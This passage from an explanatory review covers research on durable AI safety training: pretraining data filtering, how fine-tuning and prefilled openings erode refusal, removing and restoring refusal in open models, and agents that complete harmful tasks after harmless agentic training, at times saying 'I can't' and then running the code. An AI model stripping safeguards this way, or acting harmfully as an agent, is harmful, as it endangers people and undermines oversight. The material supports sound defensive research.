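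This suggests a remedy for developers who have no oracle. They can apply an ordinary unlearning method, then use distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. The new model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, which mostly don't reveal the hidden knowledge. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which allowed up to 500 steps of relearning, distilled models relearned far more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the unlearning. Distillation helped less after RMU, which had damaged the arithmetic model's addition and subtraction more than another method had.

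Distilling into random weights costs about as much as training a model from scratch, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (none of the old weights left). They then repaired the model by distillation. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as ones trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute.

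The gains were less clear on an existing model. The method slowed relearning of WMDP material in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU performance fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues intervened earlier, keeping hazardous knowledge out of their models by filtering the pretraining data. They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, using the full data for some and filtered data for others. Their simplest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of biological threat vocabulary, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. In a more careful version, a classifier rechecked the documents flagged in the data for the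 last stage of training and restored some of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

Filtering did not visibly lower scores on general benchmarks, including MMLU without its biology subjects. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology, and scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is over ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining can withstand. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores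 on hazardous biology didn't change.

305 million tokens is not much, less than 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP and its training texts cost over $200,000 to make. The models were also weak. The researchers trained the unfiltered one only until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Because always choosing the longest answer scores nearly as well, they used harder versions of the test for their main results.

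Companies have tried filtering too. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic pretrained models without text that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about weapons. This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the chance baseline, and preserved useful abilities. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of an open-weight model for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model card quoted in Fortune (2025). But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that such companies disclose very little about how they filter.

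### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Several later studies trained models of different sizes to see how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues did, and they mostly filtered out harmless material as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights that knew biology but not medicine. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a useful document may contain only a few sentences of medicine. For the largest model, token filtering had the same effect as cutting the compute spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both factors grew with model size. The model scored around chance on two sets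 of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. They also found filtering ten times as robust to retraining as a leading unlearning method.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data hurt larger models more on viral tasks, and restoring their performance took more resources. Performance on other proteins didn't suffer.

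*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines data filtering with a change to the training objective. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made some of those documents *less* predictable to the model. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In the table, RMU was applied to the model with document filtering.

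| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU added little to filtering at any size, while suppression during pretraining multiplied the retraining needed by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest. The largest model's general prediction loss barely changed, but it got worse at biology questions, by somewhat more than with document filtering alone.

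The numbers in the table are much smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens, but the two tests measure different things. Predicting medical papers depends partly on their style, which a model can pick up quickly without learning much medicine. On medical questions, the suppressed models kept an advantage over document filtering throughout the retraining, but ended up level with token filtering. So the factor of 20 probably overstates how much longer suppression would keep medical knowledge inaccessible.

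Training against the unwanted material may not help. O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing deliberately false biology to their training data and found no convincing benefit. Their filtered models often scored higher on hazardous biology afterwards, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the subject's vocabulary and style.

Another approach lets the model learn the material but confines it to weights that the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this during pretraining. It reports a better trade-off between what the model loses and what it keeps than filtering achieves, though the method uses more compute. The approach is harder to apply to a model that already has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) expanded such a model with removable parts and directed hazardous training text into them. With that step alone,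 the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the researchers removed the new parts, because the original weights still held hazardous knowledge. The paper adds other steps to move this older knowledge out.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary, so a search tool could undo some of the protection. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interferes with how the model processes hazardous text, whatever its source. Filtering and circuit breaking together protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination held up when the model was both retrained and given the summary. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document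 may not need much help from the model.

A company that runs its own model could turn this weakness into an advantage by serving a filtered model to everyone and giving vetted researchers access to a database of the missing material. Li and colleagues suggested something similar for unlearning, where only approved users would have access to the original model.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes left models easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. They suspect that helping with a biological weapon requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, while being rude or compliant requires no particular fact. If so, removing documents can prevent a model from helping with a weapon but not from being rude or compliant.

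Those toxicity results raise the worry that a model can't learn to refuse to help with a danger it doesn't know about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their medicine-filtered models to refuse medical questions. These models learned to refuse better than unfiltered ones did, which suggests that developers can combine filtering with refusal training. Later training could still weaken the refusals.

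## How later fine-tuning weakens refusal

Companies often fine-tune an assistant again after its safety training, for instance to teach it about their own products. This can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat further SFT on several datasets, then sent them 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses rated 5 before and after the extra training.

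| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0.0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfil most harmful requests, although none of the test requests appeared in the training data. Ordinary data had a weaker effect, but one pass through Alpaca or Dolly (everyday instructions) or LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) still made refusal less reliable. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the most fragile.

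Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training on helpful answers might conflict with it. Neither explains why ten examples could undo so much of the effect of safety training that used thousands or millions.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

A year later, Qi and a different group of colleagues proposed that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took harmful answers $y$ that a jailbroken model had written. At each position $k$ in an answer, they compared an assistant's predictions for the next token with those of its pre-trained version:

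$$D_k = \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right].$$

If $D_k$ is large, safety training has changed what the model would write after the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Refusal is fragile if safety training only makes a model less likely to start a harmful answer. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of starting one and, once it has started, a 90% chance of finishing, so it gives the full answer 54% of the time. If safety training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, the model gives the full answer less than once in a thousand attempts. But it still finishes 90% of the answers it starts, so anything that raises the chance of starting back to 60% brings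 back nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

Safety training can achieve most of its goal by teaching a model to begin with a refusal, because a pre-trained model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its pre-trained version gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the rate for pre-trained Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%.

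The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. SFT data rarely includes responses that start to help with a crime and then stop. In RLHF, the reward model scores only what the model writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it rarely loses reward for how it would continue one.

A few harmful examples can do so much damage partly because SFT pushes hardest on improbable tokens, and the opening of a harmful answer is very improbable for a safety-trained model. Later tokens are already likely, so they get a much weaker push. Early training therefore mostly changes the model's predictions for the first few tokens, on which refusal depends. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. They suspect that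 the first tokens also play an important part when the training data is harmless.

### From recognising harm to refusing

If later training mainly disturbs how a response starts, a model that has stopped refusing may still recognise harmful requests. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) looked for signs of this in two newer open models. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table gives each model's attack success rate and MMLU score as percentages.

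| Later training | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples made Llama fulfil three-quarters of the harmful requests. More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. After SFT on about 10,000 extra refusals, Llama fulfilled none of the requests, but the same 100 examples raised the rate to 59.6%. Even the 100 harmless examples whose training signal conflicted least with refusal raised attack success above 52%, although some earlier researchers had blamed examples that do conflict with it.

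Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison. It was mild for Qwen after 100 examples, but Llama lost nearly 14 points on MMLU, and after 5,000 examples Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. This kind of training damages a model in many ways. With LoRA, refusal survived 100 examples and weakened with 5,000, and these results are probably a better guide to careful fine-tuning.

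The researchers converted the activations at each layer of the Llama model into token scores, as if that layer were the last. They then took the highest score of any token that opens a refusal and subtracted the highest score of any token that opens a compliant answer. Before the Alpaca training, this margin became positive in the late layers on harmful prompts, so the model refused. After the training, the refusal tokens' scores still rose through the network, but the compliance tokens' scores rose earlier and ended higher, so the refusal signal no longer determined the response.

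Guo and colleagues place the damage in the last layers. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin. This result does little to locate the damage, because the final layer's activation directly determines the next token and would carry over the refusal wherever the change had occurred. Copying activations from earlier layers restored less, which is better evidence and suggests that the late layers now handle the same signals differently.

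They also measured how sensitive refusal was to small changes in each block of weights, using

$$A = \lambda_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}\right),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful prompt $i$, and $\lambda_{\max}$ picks out the direction in which a small step has the largest effect. In the last layer's MLP this sensitivity rose 11.2 times after the Alpaca training, compared with 1.2 times in a similar test on science questions. But gradients like these usually grow as a response becomes less probable, so the increase could be a result of the lost refusals and not their cause.

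Refusal was easy to restore. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero. After training on 5,000, it took 50. Without further training, starting the response with a refusal phrase cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with about 10,000 extra refusals. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still knew what was harmful. The retraining result fits that view, but the refusal phrase is weak evidence for it. The phrase worked just as well on Qi and colleagues' pre-trained models, which had never learned to refuse.

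### Side effects of reducing errors and false refusals

Later training meant to make a model more truthful can also weaken refusal. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) trained a small addition to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. This gave them a direction in the model's activations that led towards falsehoods. Steering the model the opposite way made it more accurate, but also more likely to fulfil harmful requests. With moderate steering, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 15.6% and attack success from 0.8% to 2.2%. With the strongest steering, accuracy reached 26.1% and attack success 74.8%.

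The researchers then switched off attention heads one at a time. They called a head a hallucination head if switching it off weakened the wrong answer more than the right one, and a refusal head if it weakened refusals more than harmful answers. Many heads fit both definitions. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore argue that training a model on a harmless task, which teaches it to stop making errors, weakens heads the model also relies on to refuse. Ordinary SFT on common-sense questions did raise attack success on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.8% to 9.2%.

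The overlap supports this explanation but does not establish it. Disabling the 20 heads with the most overlap made the model refuse less, but this was expected because the researchers had chosen those heads partly for their role in refusal. The conflict may also have more to do with the model's tendency to answer than with truth. Son and colleagues found that the internal shifts towards abstaining and refusing point in similar directions, so a push towards giving an answer could weaken both.

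Efforts to reduce false refusals carry a related risk. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues trained safety-tuned models to give harmless answers to harmless prompts that the models had initially refused. They found that this training could also make the models comply with harmful requests, but only when it changed the models' behaviour by a large amount and the prompts lacked any superficial feature that let the models learn a narrow exception.

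One comparison used two datasets, only one of which had a superficial cue. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused 91% of the prompts in one and 94% in the other. After training on the dataset without the cue, it failed to refuse 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests, compared with 5% after training on the other. Each figure comes from a single training run and counts any response without a refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, which can greatly exaggerate how much help a model gives. But the gap is large, and a judge model's ratings on a harmfulness scale also showed substantial harm in the researchers' main experiments.

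This may explain part of the trade-off in Xue and colleagues' work on refusal triggers, where training on matched harmless prompts reduced false refusals but made attacks succeed more often. The model may have learned to answer anything that looks alarming, including harmful requests. Developers who correct false refusals therefore need to test the model on harmful requests again, even if all the new data is harmless.

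### Six objectives on harmless tasks

The choice of objective might also affect how much refusal survives. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned five open assistants on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using LoRA throughout. They compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three variations on SFT:

- **KL regularization** adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.
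- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before each prompt, so that the model can tie its behaviour to the label.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour, such as a logical fallacy, to half of the training prompts. The model should then link the behaviour to the request and not adopt it elsewhere.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the fine-tuning objectives hardly differed in safety after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, but differed sharply after more. Models trained with SFT or DPO became the most vulnerable to jailbreaks, while those trained with ORPO or KL regularization resisted them better. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. The ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, and the one trained with inoculation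 prompting solved 73.5%. Choosing ORPO over inoculation prompting would therefore lower accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for a difference in safety that could easily be chance.

The pattern is less clear in the researchers' averages over all training lengths and five jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
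|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL regularization | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

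For engineering, law and cybersecurity, all the intervals overlap. The objectives separate only on GSM8K, and their order there is not the one Vennemeyer and colleagues describe. If all six had started out about equally vulnerable and SFT had become the most vulnerable, SFT should have the highest average. It has the second lowest, and its interval lies entirely below that of KL regularization. The plot that most clearly shows SFT and DPO becoming more vulnerable than the rest covers a single jailbreak, which may be why it disagrees with an average over five.

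The poor result for KL regularization is weak evidence about the method in general, because the penalty's weight was only 0.001. At that weight, a divergence of 10 adds 0.01 to the loss, so the training was close to plain SFT.

ORPO's advantage on GSM8K is more convincing, but the objective may not be the cause. Vennemeyer and colleagues say they held the data fixed, but DPO and ORPO needed a rejected response for every prompt, and they included unsafe responses among these. Models trained with DPO or ORPO therefore received some safety training that the SFT models did not. The unsafe examples were not enough on their own, since DPO did no better than SFT. They may have helped only in combination with ORPO's imitation term, or ORPO may have preserved refusal because the model learned less overall, as its lower accuracy suggests. Using wrong but harmless answers as the rejected responses would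 show whether ORPO still has an advantage without safety data.

The study also gives some idea of how much the starting model matters. With 25,000 tokens of training, results for the five assistants clustered by model, and they began to cluster by objective only at 400,000 tokens.

### Removing refusal and putting it back

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied the deliberate removal of refusal, which matters because anyone can publish an altered version of an open model. They used DPO, ORPO and four parameter-efficient forms of SFT, including LoRA, to remove refusal from four assistants and then restore it in two of them. Three judge models voted on whether each response to 1,900 unsafe questions was safe.

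ORPO removed refusal most effectively, and it was the only method that worked on Gemma-2-9B. Yet the four assistants kept most of their general ability. Their average score on four standard benchmarks was 74.7 before the removal and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method. The safety training had therefore held back abilities that the models still had, as Arditi and colleagues also found when they removed the refusal direction.

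Restoring refusal was harder. DPO worked best overall, but it noticeably reduced Llama-3.1-8B's general ability. These two results may be connected, because DPO can lower its loss without making good refusals more probable, and a judge that looks only for harm would count a muddled response as safe. Zhang and colleagues scored safety and general ability separately, so their scores can't show how often muddled responses were counted as safe.

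Most attempts to remove Gemma's refusals had little effect, but further safety training with LoRA or ORPO made these largely intact versions less safe. This may be because the data used to restore refusals was worse than Google's original training data. In Llama, how well restoration worked depended on the data as well as the method, and a dataset that covered more kinds of harm worked better than a narrower one. Repeated rounds of removal and restoration reduced the models' general ability and made both removal and restoration harder.

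Refusal can also return without dedicated safety training. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in five models by editing their weights. SFT on ordinary data in which about one response in a thousand was a refusal then raised the average refusal rate from 6% to 61%.

### Models that look alike after SFT

These studies start from assistants with different histories, so it is hard to say why one loses more refusal than another. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) created models with almost the same history by continuing the pretraining of six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B, each for 500 million tokens on a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on descriptions of harmful requests with unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All six then went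 through identical SFT, which included examples of refusal.

After SFT, the web version and the safety version were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. The researchers then trained both with DPO on the same 60,000 pairs of ordinary responses, and measured how much refusal each version lost:

$$E = R(\text{after SFT}) - R(\text{after DPO}),$$

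where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses.

| Harmful requests | Loss, web version | Loss, safety version |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The same thing happened when GRPO rewarded the models for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both versions learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 points in the safety version. Rewarding correct arithmetic can therefore weaken refusal as a side effect, much as rewarding correct answers can weaken abstention.

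The DPO loss and data were the same for both versions, so they cannot explain the difference. Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how well their refusals survive later fine-tuning, and ordinary safety tests would not detect this. A developer could check by briefly fine-tuning copies of each model on harmless data and testing them again.

Protection depended on the kind of text. Text about norms and AI governance gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned more than refusal phrases. However, the experiment used small models. The safety text also only slowed the erosion, with an average loss of 24 points.

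### Protecting refusal during later training

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the new data, but this only partly preserved the original refusals when Qi and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% without safety examples, to 19.7% with 500 and to 22.1% with 1,000. When they fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples instead, adding 100 safety examples reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning.

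Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to zero with far fewer examples, but they used different models and added the examples after the harmless training instead of during it. In either case, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model can again tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding more refusals to Alpaca led to more false refusals, so a developer who repairs a model this way should also test it on harmless prompts that sound alarming.

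If refusal depends on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should protect refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a loss that treats each position in the response differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\, d_t\right), \qquad d_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $d_t$ measures how much more probable token $t$ has become since the later training began. Compared with SFT, each token's push is multiplied by

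$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(-\beta_t\, d_t).$$

At the start, $d_t = 0$, so $w_t = 1$ and training proceeds as in SFT. If a token then becomes about seven times more probable, $d_t = 2$. With $\beta_t = 2$, which the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, $w_t$ drops to 0.04 and the token's probability almost stops changing. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, which they used after the fifth token, $w_t$ is still 0.90. The model can therefore keep learning the rest of each answer while the opening stays close to what it was.

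The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had an attack success rate of 1.5% at the start.

| Later training data | Attack success: SFT | Attack success: constrained | Task score: SFT | Task score: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

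The remedy restrains the early tokens much more than the rest of the response and preserves most of the refusals, which is the best evidence that the early tokens matter. It lowered the GSM8K score by over four points but had little effect on scores for the other tasks. In Gemma-1.1-7B, by contrast, ordinary SFT on the three harmless datasets raised attack success by at most 1.1 points, so there was almost no loss of refusals to prevent.

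A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose such a loss. The loss offers no protection once someone has downloaded the weights, because that person can train with any loss they like. Any protection for an open model therefore has to be in place before release.

One way to do this is to make refusal deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer has already begun and the response breaks off into a refusal. For a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, the safety part of the loss is

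$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k}),$$

where $k$ is zero half the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. They also trained the model to reproduce its original responses to ordinary instructions. When the researchers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 57.0% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. The share of ordinary responses that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The retrained model lost less refusal when fine-tuned on harmless data, but training on harmful data still broke it.

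DPO can also produce deeper refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This explains why the model better resisted attacks that write the start of its answer, but it doesn't show that the model's refusals would survive later training. In an NC State announcement, Jianwei Li, who co-wrote a paper on superficial safety training, calls for models that keep reassessing throughout a response whether to continue.

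Another option is to keep later training away from the parts of the model that carry refusal. Mahmoud and colleagues first identified features of the activations that were specific to refusal. At each training step they then removed the part of the update that would have changed those features:

$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_{S}(g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\Pi_S(g)$ is its projection onto the space $S$ that the refusal features span. If $S$ were the first of two coordinates, an update of (0.3, 0.5) would become (0, 0.5). After training on common-sense questions, attack success on AdvBench was 0.6%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary SFT. The paper gives the SFT model's average accuracy as 56.2%, but the seven scores it lists average 68.7%, so the gain in accuracy over SFT was about 6 points and not 19. Plain LoRA did nearly as well on safety, with attack success of 2.9%, and was slightly more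 accurate (76.4% compared with 75.1%).

LoRA requires the fewest resources of these protections, but Guo and colleagues found that it protects less as the amount of training data grows. They also tried steering training towards weights where small changes matter less, but this protected Llama much less than LoRA did, even at 100 examples.

Developers could also use safety text late in pretraining, as Lu and colleagues did, but its position affects how much refusal the model loses during DPO. They trained two versions of a model on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by 2.6 points on AdvBench and 34.8 on XSTest's unsafe prompts in the version that saw the safety text last, compared with 12.7 and 50.7 in the version that saw it first.

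The benefit also shrinks as safety text makes up a smaller share of training. When the 500 million tokens of safety text equaled 1% of the pretraining that came before, they preserved about 9 points of refusal. At 0.1% they preserved 3 points, and at 0.0125%, in a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, about half a point. A developer of a large model would therefore need far more safety text than Lu and colleagues used. Their safety version also refused more harmless prompts than the web version and lost about 0.9 points of general ability. The two versions' responses differed at most weakly in harm, as rated by a classifier, so many of the refusals that survived may have prevented little harm.

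## Refraining from actions in AI agents

Developers also use later training to turn assistants into agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. A chat model that fails to refuse produces harmful text, but an agent may also take harmful actions, such as sending an email or deleting files.

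### From refusing in chat to refusing as an agent

In tests of 2024 models, refusal learned in conversation carried over poorly to tool use. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) summarizes several results for plain requests without jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 12% in chat and 74% when it controlled a browser. Chiang and colleagues gave a web agent malicious tasks that the underlying model always refused in chat, and the agent failed to decline 46.6% of them. Each comparison used the same model in both settings, so the failures came from refusals that generalized too narrowly, not from a loss of the ability to refuse.

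*AgentHarm* (2024) tests agents on harmful tasks that take several tool calls, using simulated tools. Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2% on plain requests. Like StrongREJECT, the benchmark measures ability as well as willingness.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and some, such as Sonnet 5, refuse malicious coding requests more reliably than their predecessors.

### How harmless agent training changes refusal

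To make agents more capable, developers often fine-tune them on records of completed tasks. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) did this with five models in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, using SFT on harmless browsing or coding tasks. The table shows some of their results before and after training, as percentages.

| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
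|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals account for only part of the increase. On the web, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused 82.5% of the harmful web tasks, presumably because it tried and failed. After training, that share fell to 30.2%. Qwen had rarely refused these tasks to begin with, so much of its increase in harmful completions came from getting better at using a browser. Llama and Gemini, however, lost most of their refusals.

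The web results are rough. Judging by the percentages, there appear to have been only 63 harmful tasks. In another of the paper's experiments, a fine-tuned Llama agent completed 76.2% of them and refused none.

Before the training, all of Llama's web refusals began with "I cannot". Afterwards, words that begin a task became much more probable, much as Qi and colleagues found for harmful answers in chat. Hahm and colleagues tried starting each response with "I can't". On the web, this cut the share of harmful tasks the agent completed from 76.2% to zero, but it also cut the share of harmless ones from 22.4% to 10.3%. In the coding tests, the share of harmful tasks completed fell only from 63.4% to 48.1%. An agent can write "I can't" and then run the code anyway, so a refusal phrase is weaker evidence of restraint in an agent than in a chat model.

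The researchers then searched for better openings. GPT-4o proposed 100 of them over 20 rounds, and a program scored each by how many harmless tasks the agent completed and how many harmful ones it refused. The best openings raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 in coding, and lowered success on harmless tasks by only 1.8 points. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it protects an agent only while the developer controls how its responses begin.

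General safety tests may not show the effects of agent training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on several sets of agent data, some harmless and some generated with prompts for harmful behaviour. All the models' scores fell by similar amounts on general safety tests and did not fall on MMLU, but the models behaved clearly differently as agents. Filtering out the harmful actions did not stop models from learning bad behaviour from the data.

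### Claude's attacks on real systems during tests

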